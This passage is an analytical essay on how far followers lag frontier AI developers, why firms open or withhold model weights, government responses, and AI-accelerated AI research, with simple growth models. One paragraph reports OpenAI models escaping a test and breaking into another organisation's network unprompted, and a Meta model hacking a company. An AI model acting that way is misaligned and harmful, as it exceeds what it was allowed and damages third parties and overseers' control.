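Some of that difference may come from DeepSeek's choice of tests rather than from tuning. Private tests can also make the lag look too long. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and setup mistakes there can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had some access to one of the private mathematics tests, which might have raised its models' scores. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain the eight-month lag CAISI found, because CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on servers it controlled and reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA result.

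Followers' models seem less reliable over long tasks. Short tests miss this, so they also make the lag look shorter than it is. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short cybersecurity tasks but almost seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind.

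Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in the same simulation, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still found a large capability gap between it and the best US models. Kimi reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. The best US models reached step 28.5 on average and completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi in none.

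A lower price can partly make up for lower reliability. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI spent an average of $12.50 per run with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a user could buy about 45 DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run. A lag estimate that ignores cost may therefore be too long for someone on a fixed budget who can easily check whether an attempt has worked. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, which would tend to lengthen its estimate of the lag.

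The choice of tasks can make the measured gap larger or smaller. Moonshot published Kimi K3's results on 35 tests. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The tests focused heavily on images and work with software tools, and none covered cybersecurity. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index, about a third of its lag on the ECI. The Intelligence Index gives 58 per cent of its weight to short programming problems and tasks for AI agents.

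Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 came first in a web page design contest but was 92 points behind Fable 5 on professional knowledge work. On the usual scale for such ratings, Fable 5 would win about 63 per cent of direct comparisons. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws. However, GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's broader cybersecurity index.

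Safeguards may explain part of this contrast, because a model that refuses dangerous requests can lose marks on tasks it could have done. Fable 5 handed about 8 per cent of the tasks in the Intelligence Index to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Some testers also count a refusal as a failure. Both practices lower the leaders' scores and make the lag look shorter than it is. CAISI avoids most of the problem by testing US models with their outer layer of safeguards turned off.

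The most serious error comes from release dates, because developers use their models before they release them and withhold some altogether. To compare what two developers have internally, one would need to correct for both delays:

internal lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay.

Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the public got a comparable model, Fable 5, 105 days later, on 9 June. If a follower released its own model a month after finishing it, the lag between the two companies' internal models would be about two and a half months longer than the lag between their public releases. This example is only a rough guide, because the staff may have started with a weaker version than the one Anthropic later announced.

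Comparing release dates can make a leader look like a follower. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, had an ECI score of 156.2, a level that Google had passed 56 days earlier. But nine days before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates would score 161, higher than any model then on sale. Followers may have unreleased models too, so counting unreleased models could make the lags longer or shorter. American developers probably hold their best models back for longer, partly because they do more safety testing, and in that case the published lags are too short.

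### Whether the lag is changing

Chinese developers are clearly closer to the leaders than they were in early 2024, when their lag reached 14 months. The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, but the earlier study averaged the lag over levels of capability, while the later one averaged it over days and so included the time between releases. The earlier estimate also had a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the increase may not be real.

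Raschka's launch-day figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, Kimi K3 95 days in July 2026 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. The forum analysis found that the lag was shortest around R1's release and had grown since, on both public and private tests.

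Other measurements suggest that followers narrowed the gap in 2026. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by 6 to 10 months on cybersecurity, compared with 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. Those two had matched only closed models that predate the large jumps of April 2026, so the comparison can't show how quickly followers will match those jumps. Mozilla put the ECI gap at 5 points on 1 September 2026, down from an average of 8 between January and May, but the lower figure is for a single day soon after the release of Kimi K3's weights.

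Mozilla also estimates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would close their 4.4-month lag in about 11 months. Mozilla calls its calculation simplified, and a small change in either rate would change the result a lot. By contrast, scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models on the ECI never meet.

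Together, the measurements suggest that followers' released models have stayed roughly three to eight months behind the leaders' since early 2025, and closer to eight months on tests that developers could not prepare for. Followers have therefore roughly kept pace while the frontier has moved faster than before. These figures cover only released models, so the lag between internal models could have grown without appearing in them.

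## Whether firms and governments will keep models open

Followers stay close to the leaders partly because several followers publish their weights and the leaders sell access to strong models. None of these firms has to keep doing this. A developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded, but it can keep its next model closed.

### Why firms release weights, and why they stop

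Giving away a model that was expensive to develop can be profitable if the firm also sells something the model's users need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), uses the example of a software company that gives away a program to create demand for its technical support. A cloud company can do the same with an AI model, since anyone who uses the model needs servers to run it. The free model also hurts competitors that depend on selling access to their own, because customers won't pay much more for a model that is only slightly better.

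Followers also release weights to win users. Mozilla reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, Google's models received the most requests for 51 weeks until DeepSeek's overtook them in August 2026. These figures leave out customers who deal with a developer directly. Outsiders may also improve an open model at their own expense, for example by adapting it to new chips. Bostrom points out that openness also helps to recruit researchers, especially talented young ones who want to build a reputation.

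The main reason for firms to stop releasing model weights is lost revenue. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on a model and expects to sell a quadrillion tokens. To recover the money, it must charge 20 cents per million tokens on top of its running costs. Another company that downloads the weights for free can sell the same model without the extra 20 cents and undercut the developer.

Some developers of open models use their licences to claim a share of what hosting companies earn. Under Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, a company that uses the model in its products must display the words "Built with Muse", and needs a separate agreement with Meta if its whole business takes in more than $20 million a month (Lambert, 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Other open developers set similar limits. Lambert expects many users to ignore Meta's licence, which no court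 has yet tested.

Developers find it harder to afford releasing weights for free as training costs rise. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert predicted that Chinese open-weight developers would have trouble raising money, perhaps before the end of the year, and that the effects would appear in their models three to nine months later. In August, DeepSeek raised its output price to between 2.3 and 4.6 times the earlier level, the first such increase by an open developer in Mozilla's records.

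Misuse is another reason for caution. A developer that runs its own model can block a criminal's account, but it cannot cut off someone who runs the model on their own servers.

### How firms have changed course

Meta became known for its open Llama models. In July 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might open fewer models, and its next main series, Muse, was closed at first. In August 2026, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would again open some of its models (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Meta released the small Muse Glimmer first. On 15 October it released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and extra safety training (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most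 Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026).

Meta has not gone back to releasing its best models openly. Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2 (PyTorch, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights*, 2026), and Meta had launched version 1.3 six weeks before releasing it. Just before the open release, Meta introduced a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and kept it closed. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. Zuckerberg had recently suggested that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret.

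OpenAI has become a little more open. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in January 2025 that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. That August it released two open-weight models, the smaller of which can run on an ordinary home computer. eMarketer's *OpenAI joins AWS ranks with new open-weight models* presents them as a response to Llama, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI's open models were much less reliable than its closed ones, and in one test they gave false answers to about half the questions, compared with 16 per cent for o1.

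A wave of open releases in China followed the success of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had argued that closed models were better, but Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models that June. Moonshot did the same with Kimi K2 in July. DeepSeek had shown with R1 that a little-known company could win users around the world with a free model, though the timing alone doesn't prove that Baidu and Moonshot were following its example.

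Alibaba releases the weights of many models but usually keeps its largest closed. In November 2026 it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights and said that the model rivalled those of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). The decision largely continued its earlier practice, since it had also kept Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max closed.

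Moonshot has gone further than Meta or Alibaba by opening its strongest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it first removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement. Because the weights are public, somebody else could also train the model on the missing material.

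Amazon's reasons for opening Ergo are easier to see. In *Introducing Amazon Ergo*, Amazon (2026) said that customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware and adapt it with their own data. Amazon also rents out servers and designs AI chips, so it can earn money when customers run Ergo on them. Millward (2026), in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity*, describes a fast version on Amazon's newest chips that produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard cloud version. Customers can run the weights elsewhere, but they need Amazon's servers to use those chips. Amazon also had no technical lead to give away, since Ergo scored 65 per cent on the company's own unpublished programming tasks, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 59 but well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.

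Most of these firms opened models that were weaker than the leaders' best models, their own best models, or both. Their behaviour suggests that a follower may stop opening its top model once it can sell that model at a leader's price. Moonshot is the main exception so far.

### Models that firms withhold

A leading firm can also decline to sell its best model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that they could repair their software first. It later released the comparable Fable 5 with added safeguards. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

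Unreleased models have produced some remarkable research. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of an error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Ten days later an internal Claude model found a faster way to solve 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, which refuted a hypothesis that many other results in computer science depended on. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), no human helped the model find the central algorithm.

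These results are good evidence that the internal frontier is ahead of the public one, but they don't show by how many months. To find out, someone would have to test a public model on the same problems with the same amount of compute. A firm that withholds a model from the public can still choose to let some outsiders use it. A start-up called Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove a well-known conjecture in quantum computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

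Developers seldom reveal when their staff began to use a model, so only a few delays are known. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before the company announced it and 105 days before the release of Fable 5. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. Some models are never released. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI cancelled the October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after disappointing safety tests and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. The delays seem to range from a few months to more than half a year, depending on how long a company spends on testing and safeguards.

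### What governments have done

In the summer of 2025, the US Commerce Department drafted rules that would have used its powers over supply chains to restrict Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials also drafted an order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted, Tom's Hardware reports. Other officials stopped these plans because they feared that regulation would slow innovation. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the plans, and officials discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the models' developers, according to The Decoder's summary of New York Times reporting.

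The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It compares open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet and many military systems. The signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" (quoted in ComplexDiscovery). Within about a week the letter had 235 signatories. OpenAI and Google signed after the first day, and Amazon signed later. Anthropic was not on the 28 July list.

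Many of the signatories had money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services, and that many supporters want to weaken Anthropic and OpenAI's hold on the market. Their argument could still be right, but the number of signatures is weaker evidence for it than it would be if the signatories had nothing to gain.

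In the end the US government did not ban open weights. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of frontier models in early August and left open models out of it, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The White House kept the option of acting against particular Chinese companies, and TechCentral reported on 21 October that federal agencies could no longer use DeepSeek.

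Limits on closed models can make open ones more attractive, because a government can't make a model's owner switch off copies that customers have already downloaded. In an August letter, Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) objected to how the Commerce Department had used a rarely invoked power against Anthropic on 12 June, in a dispute about access to advanced models. They warned that such unpredictable decisions gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open weights.

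European law gives developers only a small incentive to release open models. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but the exemption does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. A model that poses "systemic risk" must meet all the requirements whatever its licence.

China could restrict open models by controlling exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some kinds of models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify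 licensing for open-source exports.

The exemption protects weights that people can already download, so it helps those who want to keep using Kimi K3 but is less useful for unreleased models. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November despite the draft, but the ministry would gain a way to delay or refuse later releases.

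Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency made this request in December and wanted any further work confined to a small team in contact with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against the use of their models to develop new attacks. If such requests become common, governments could influence which discoveries spread, even without laws on open models.

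### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In a 2017 paper, Bostrom asked whether openness would be good for the world in the long run. He distinguished between several things a developer can be open about, because they have different effects.

| Open about | Main benefit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas and source code | Techniques spread faster, and a small group is less likely to keep the gains | More developers end up close to the leader |
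| Safety methods | Outsiders can check, improve and use them | They may reveal other technical secrets |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have more reason to trust and cooperate | Bostrom names no serious one |

He worried most about the last stage before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). If every developer has the same algorithms and code, only differences in compute and data separate them, so the race is closer. Suppose making a finished system safe takes another six months. A leader that is a year ahead can do this work and still be first, but one that is only a month ahead can't, and may have to choose between safety and winning. The same problem arises if a safe system runs more slowly than an unsafe one.

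A larger number of competitors also makes it more likely that one of them will be reckless. If each of *n* developers has an independent chance *p* of going ahead without safeguards, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 10 per cent, this is 27 per cent for three developers and 65 per cent for ten.

Openness makes it less likely that one small group will control the most powerful AI and keep the benefits. Bostrom accepted this advantage but did not think that having many AI systems would necessarily keep people safe, since systems built from the same public code might share the same flaw. He also feared that if attack turned out to be much easier than defence, any one of many independent powers could do enormous damage.

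Who gains influence from openness depends on what is scarce. If the last step is a single clever idea, public knowledge gives a small group a fair chance of finding it. Openness favours those who already have money and power if compute is scarce. The second case is closer to the situation in 2026, as five companies own about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. Bostrom thought that compute was fairly widely distributed, and that a small group was less likely to control most of it than to make a decisive discovery, but this assumption looks weaker now than it did in 2017.

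Bostrom considered whether a developer could be open early and close later. Ideas published long before the final stage of the race would probably have spread by then anyway, so early openness would do little to make the race closer. However, a developer that can close whenever it likes has not committed to sharing anything. Bostrom mentioned OpenAI as a new project with openness as part of its brand, but six years later OpenAI kept most details of GPT-4 secret.

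Bostrom was writing more about code and ideas than finished weights, and his concern about a close race applies less directly to most open-weight releases. When Amazon releases the weights of a model that is months behind the leaders, the gaps between the leaders don't change, although weaker developers can catch up with Amazon. The leading US companies are often only weeks apart even though they keep their methods secret. If one of them stopped for six months to work on safety, it would probably lose its lead even if nobody published any more research.

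### The arguments over open release

Supporters of open weights say that releasing them lets more people look for faults. Bostrom gives a good reason to expect this to help safety in particular. Developers quickly find out if a model is less capable than they thought, because it fails at its tasks, but they can believe for a long time that it is safer than it is. The best reply is that a company can let outside researchers test a model without releasing it to everyone. But the company then chooses the researchers and can end their access, which matters most when they find something that embarrasses the company.

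Developers that release a model's weights usually still keep its training data secret. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, said that organisations in health care and government want to know what that data contains, according to Fortune (2026).

Access is a stronger argument for open models, because an organisation with the weights can use them without anyone's permission and keep confidential data on its own machines. Critics can rightly answer that few organisations own enough hardware for the largest models, and that a cheap paid service reaches more people. But competing hosts can offer the same open model, so a customer who has a dispute with one can move to another.

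Zuckerberg's political case for open models is that the greatest danger is one company or government having too much control over AI. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about the specific risks that others discuss. An open model limits what its owner can charge or forbid, but it does much less to limit a company whose best model is closed, as Meta's now is. It also doesn't give anyone the compute to train the next model.

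The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. If people discover after six months that a model can help build a dangerous virus, its developer can block those requests that day if the model is closed, but copies of an open model will keep working. Users can also train away an open model's refusals. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training for this reason, but still recommends that anyone who builds on it add further protection, which a criminal has no reason to do.

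The industry letter, quoted in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*, says closed models are not safe either, because people can break into them or misuse them. Events in the summer of 2026 supported this. According to the senators' letter, OpenAI models escaped from a test in July and broke into another organisation's network without being told to. A Meta model also hacked another company days before Zuckerberg published his essay on centralisation, according to Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. These incidents are a good reason to regulate closed models, but they do not make open ones safer, and a company can at least stop a closed model after something goes wrong.

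The danger an open release adds depends on what people can already download. One more model slightly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro gives criminals almost nothing new. The first open model that could guide an amateur through a biological attack would add much more danger, so the case for waiting to release it is strong. Even a few months' delay would give defenders time to prepare, as Anthropic's partners did when they used Mythos Preview to repair software before the public had a similar model.

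Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring every model, open or closed, to pass tests for dangerous abilities before it goes on sale. This would fit the risk better than a ban based on where a model comes from. But a test in one country can't stop a release in another, and Lambert thinks bans would fail for the same reason. Training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running it for millions of users, so some other country would eventually train one and publish it.

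### What would keep each trend going

Open-weight models near the frontier can remain available even if most firms stop releasing them, because everyone can use a single strong release. If five developers each had a 50 per cent chance of closing their best models, and decided independently, the chance that all five would close them would be about 3 per cent. But their decisions are connected. Most of the strongest open developers are Chinese, so a strict version of the export rules, tighter limits on chips or a loss of investors could affect nearly all of them together. A serious attack using an open model could likewise affect governments everywhere at once.

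American cloud and chip companies are a partial substitute, since they can make money from open models without charging for the weights. Amazon will probably keep releasing open models as long as they bring customers to its servers and it has no leading model to protect. Meta's plans depend more on Mark Zuckerberg, who has changed course twice in just over a year.

Companies will probably keep withholding models while dangerous skills advance faster than safeguards. A company with too few chips may also reserve its best model for research instead of serving it to the public. But competition encourages release, because Anthropic and OpenAI need revenue to pay for their chips, and a company that holds back a model loses customers as soon as a rival sells something as good. Delays will therefore probably last months rather than years, unless the leading companies agree to wait or a government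 makes them.

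## What changes when AI does the research

When a company withholds a model from the public, its own researchers can still use it. If the model speeds up their work, the company builds its next model sooner, and its researchers get that one first too. Anthropic's staff had this kind of head start with Mythos Preview for about three and a half months.

A leader could pull ahead by using AI to do its research, even if its ideas leaked as fast as before. This process is slower than the self-improvement Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, because people still choose most of the research and have to wait for experiments to finish. But it has begun, and a few groups have tried to measure it.

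### A model with two developers

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate, not forecast, how the feedback affects a follower. It measures progress in months at the old pace, so a developer that works twice as fast as before makes two months of progress in a month.

Let *u* be the leader's speed and *v* the speed the follower could manage alone. The follower also learns from the leader, through papers, new employees, distillation and so on, and each month it absorbs a fraction *s* of the capability gap *G*. The gap then changes at the rate

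d*G*/d*t* = *u* − *v* − *sG*.

It stops changing when the follower absorbs exactly as much as the leader gains on it, which happens at

*G* = (*u* − *v*) / *s*.

Suppose the leader makes one month of progress each month, while the follower makes half a month of progress by itself and absorbs an eighth of the gap between them. The gap settles at four months of progress. At that point the follower absorbs another half month of progress each month, so it keeps pace with the leader without catching up.

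| Case | Leader's speed | Follower's own speed | Absorbed per month | Gap, in months of old progress | Lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the leader doubles its speed | 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 12 | 6 |
| Both double their speed | 2 | 1 | 0.125 | 8 | 4 |
| The follower absorbs half as much | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 8 | 8 |

If the leader alone doubles its speed, the gap in ability triples, but the time lag grows by only half, because progress that used to take the leader 12 months now takes six. If both double their speed, the gap doubles and the time lag stays the same. Secrecy that halves how much the follower absorbs from the leader also doubles the gap, even if neither works faster.

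The lag is even more misleading while the gap is still growing. These are the values after the leader alone doubles its speed:

| Months since the leader sped up | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 5.1 |
| Eventually | 12.0 | 6.0 |

The lag shrinks at first because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached at its old speed. After six months the lag is almost unchanged, though the capability gap has doubled. The fairly steady lags of the past two years therefore don't rule out a growing difference in ability, which would show up earlier in the capability gap.

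Real developers would not settle into such a steady pattern. A follower may be unable to absorb a fixed share of a very large gap, for instance if it lacks the compute to use what it learns. The leader's speed would also keep rising if each new model helped more than the last. If the leader's speed doubled every year while the follower's own speed stayed the same, the lag would level off at about six and a half months, but the gap would keep doubling every year.

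### How much faster Anthropic has become

Anthropic has published more about this than its competitors. Its essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. The best-known figures concern engineering. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May, according to State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026). Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) cites the company's securities filing for its higher figure and for a 45-fold rise since 2024 in the code each engineer contributes per day.

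The share of a company's code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much faster the company works. If engineers write as much as before and Claude adds nine times as much, the company produces ten times the code. If Claude only writes what the engineers would have typed themselves, the company produces the same amount as before and saves only the typing time, minus the time spent checking Claude's work. The total amount of code is more informative, but new code may be longer or less useful than old code.

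Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Some of his colleagues disagreed.

An extreme case illustrates his reasoning. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instant, they could only double the number of projects, and so would write only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code therefore means that the proportions are not fixed or that much of the extra code is worth less. One reply to Kwa favoured the second explanation, on the grounds that engineers can now test more ideas but find good ones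 about as often as before.

Anthropic has also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development puts the share for February at under 1 per cent. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, though, and people still supervised the work. If Claude's 26 per cent took no human time and the rest went no faster, Anthropic would get through its research about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

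Choosing what to try next is harder to automate than writing code. Anthropic tested how well Claude does this by comparing its choices with those of human researchers at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the researchers' judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This test measures research ability more directly than counting code does, but choosing the next step within a project is still a smaller decision than choosing which project to start.

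Asking employees how much time AI saves them gives weaker evidence. Anthropic used a staff survey in a February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) thought the survey showed little because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

For a more thorough check, METR staff then spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

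METR based this mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

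The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 might also exist because Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, so its models had to improve faster than the frontier as a whole. The earlier period may also exaggerate the speed-up, because it includes about six months before reasoning models arrived, and Epoch AI credits those models with faster progress on three of the four measures it examined.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace of progress has doubled, this would mean AI raised it by about four-fifths. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports. Even so, Claude could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

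Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that is accurate, the know-how needed to speed up research with AI has become worth keeping secret. In the two-developer model, keeping it secret would raise the leader's speed relative to the follower's and lower absorption.

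Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private about how much AI had sped up its research. In August it told the public that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic's central estimate was just under twice as fast, and it accepted that the true figure might be higher. By November it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it.

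### Google's different answer

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. The company credited the unusually good results of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Yet AI did nearly as much of the coding at Google as at Anthropic. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI had made 91.3 per cent of DeepMind's code changes by September. The company defines a change as fully autonomous if it needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction, and only 11.9 per cent of the completed changes met that definition.

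In an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. By this he meant AI systems that help to design, tune and debug their successors under human oversight. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu was explaining both the quality of the Gemini 4 models and how quickly they came out, with four versions released between 13 October and 18 November.

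The two statements can both be true. A company can release models more often without improving its best one any faster. Epoch AI adjusts for this in its analysis, because frequent releases can make a steady trend look steeper. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI might also be doing a lot of useful work that only keeps progress at its usual rate. The index would then show no acceleration, even though progress would slow without AI. The October report is better evidence about speed because it compares measured capability over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu gave a general explanation of recent success.

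AI may also help some companies more than others. *My picture of the present in AI*, a web forum essay, estimates that Anthropic's engineers work about 1.6 times as fast with AI but that overall progress is about 1.15 times as fast. It suggests a smaller gain at OpenAI and a much smaller one at Google DeepMind, whose models were worse at coding and research. These are one observer's guesses, and METR's later figure for Anthropic is much higher. But if Anthropic has sped up more than Google, the second row of the model's first table fits the leading companies better than the third.

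### The case for a software-driven acceleration

So far, the companies report faster progress in research that people still direct. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered what would happen if AI did all of the research. New chips and data centres take years to build, but better software can run on existing machines at once. If AI systems do the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which then improve the software further.

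Whether this loop speeds up depends on how fast good ideas become harder to find. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If *r* is 1, the AI researchers become more productive exactly as fast as their work becomes harder, and progress stays exponential. Each doubling takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes eight months:

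| Returns to research, *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months | 64 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 2 | 8 months | 5.7 months | 4 months | 2.8 months |

If *r* is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency requires four times as much total research as the last. The researchers become only twice as productive, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, the total research required rises by only about 40 per cent each time, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

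It is hard to measure *r* from past progress because companies hired more researchers and bought more chips in the same years, and the two effects are hard to separate. Past gains may also be a poor guide because some of the largest came from ideas that, like the transformer, work best at large scale. Developers would get less from such ideas with a fixed stock of chips.

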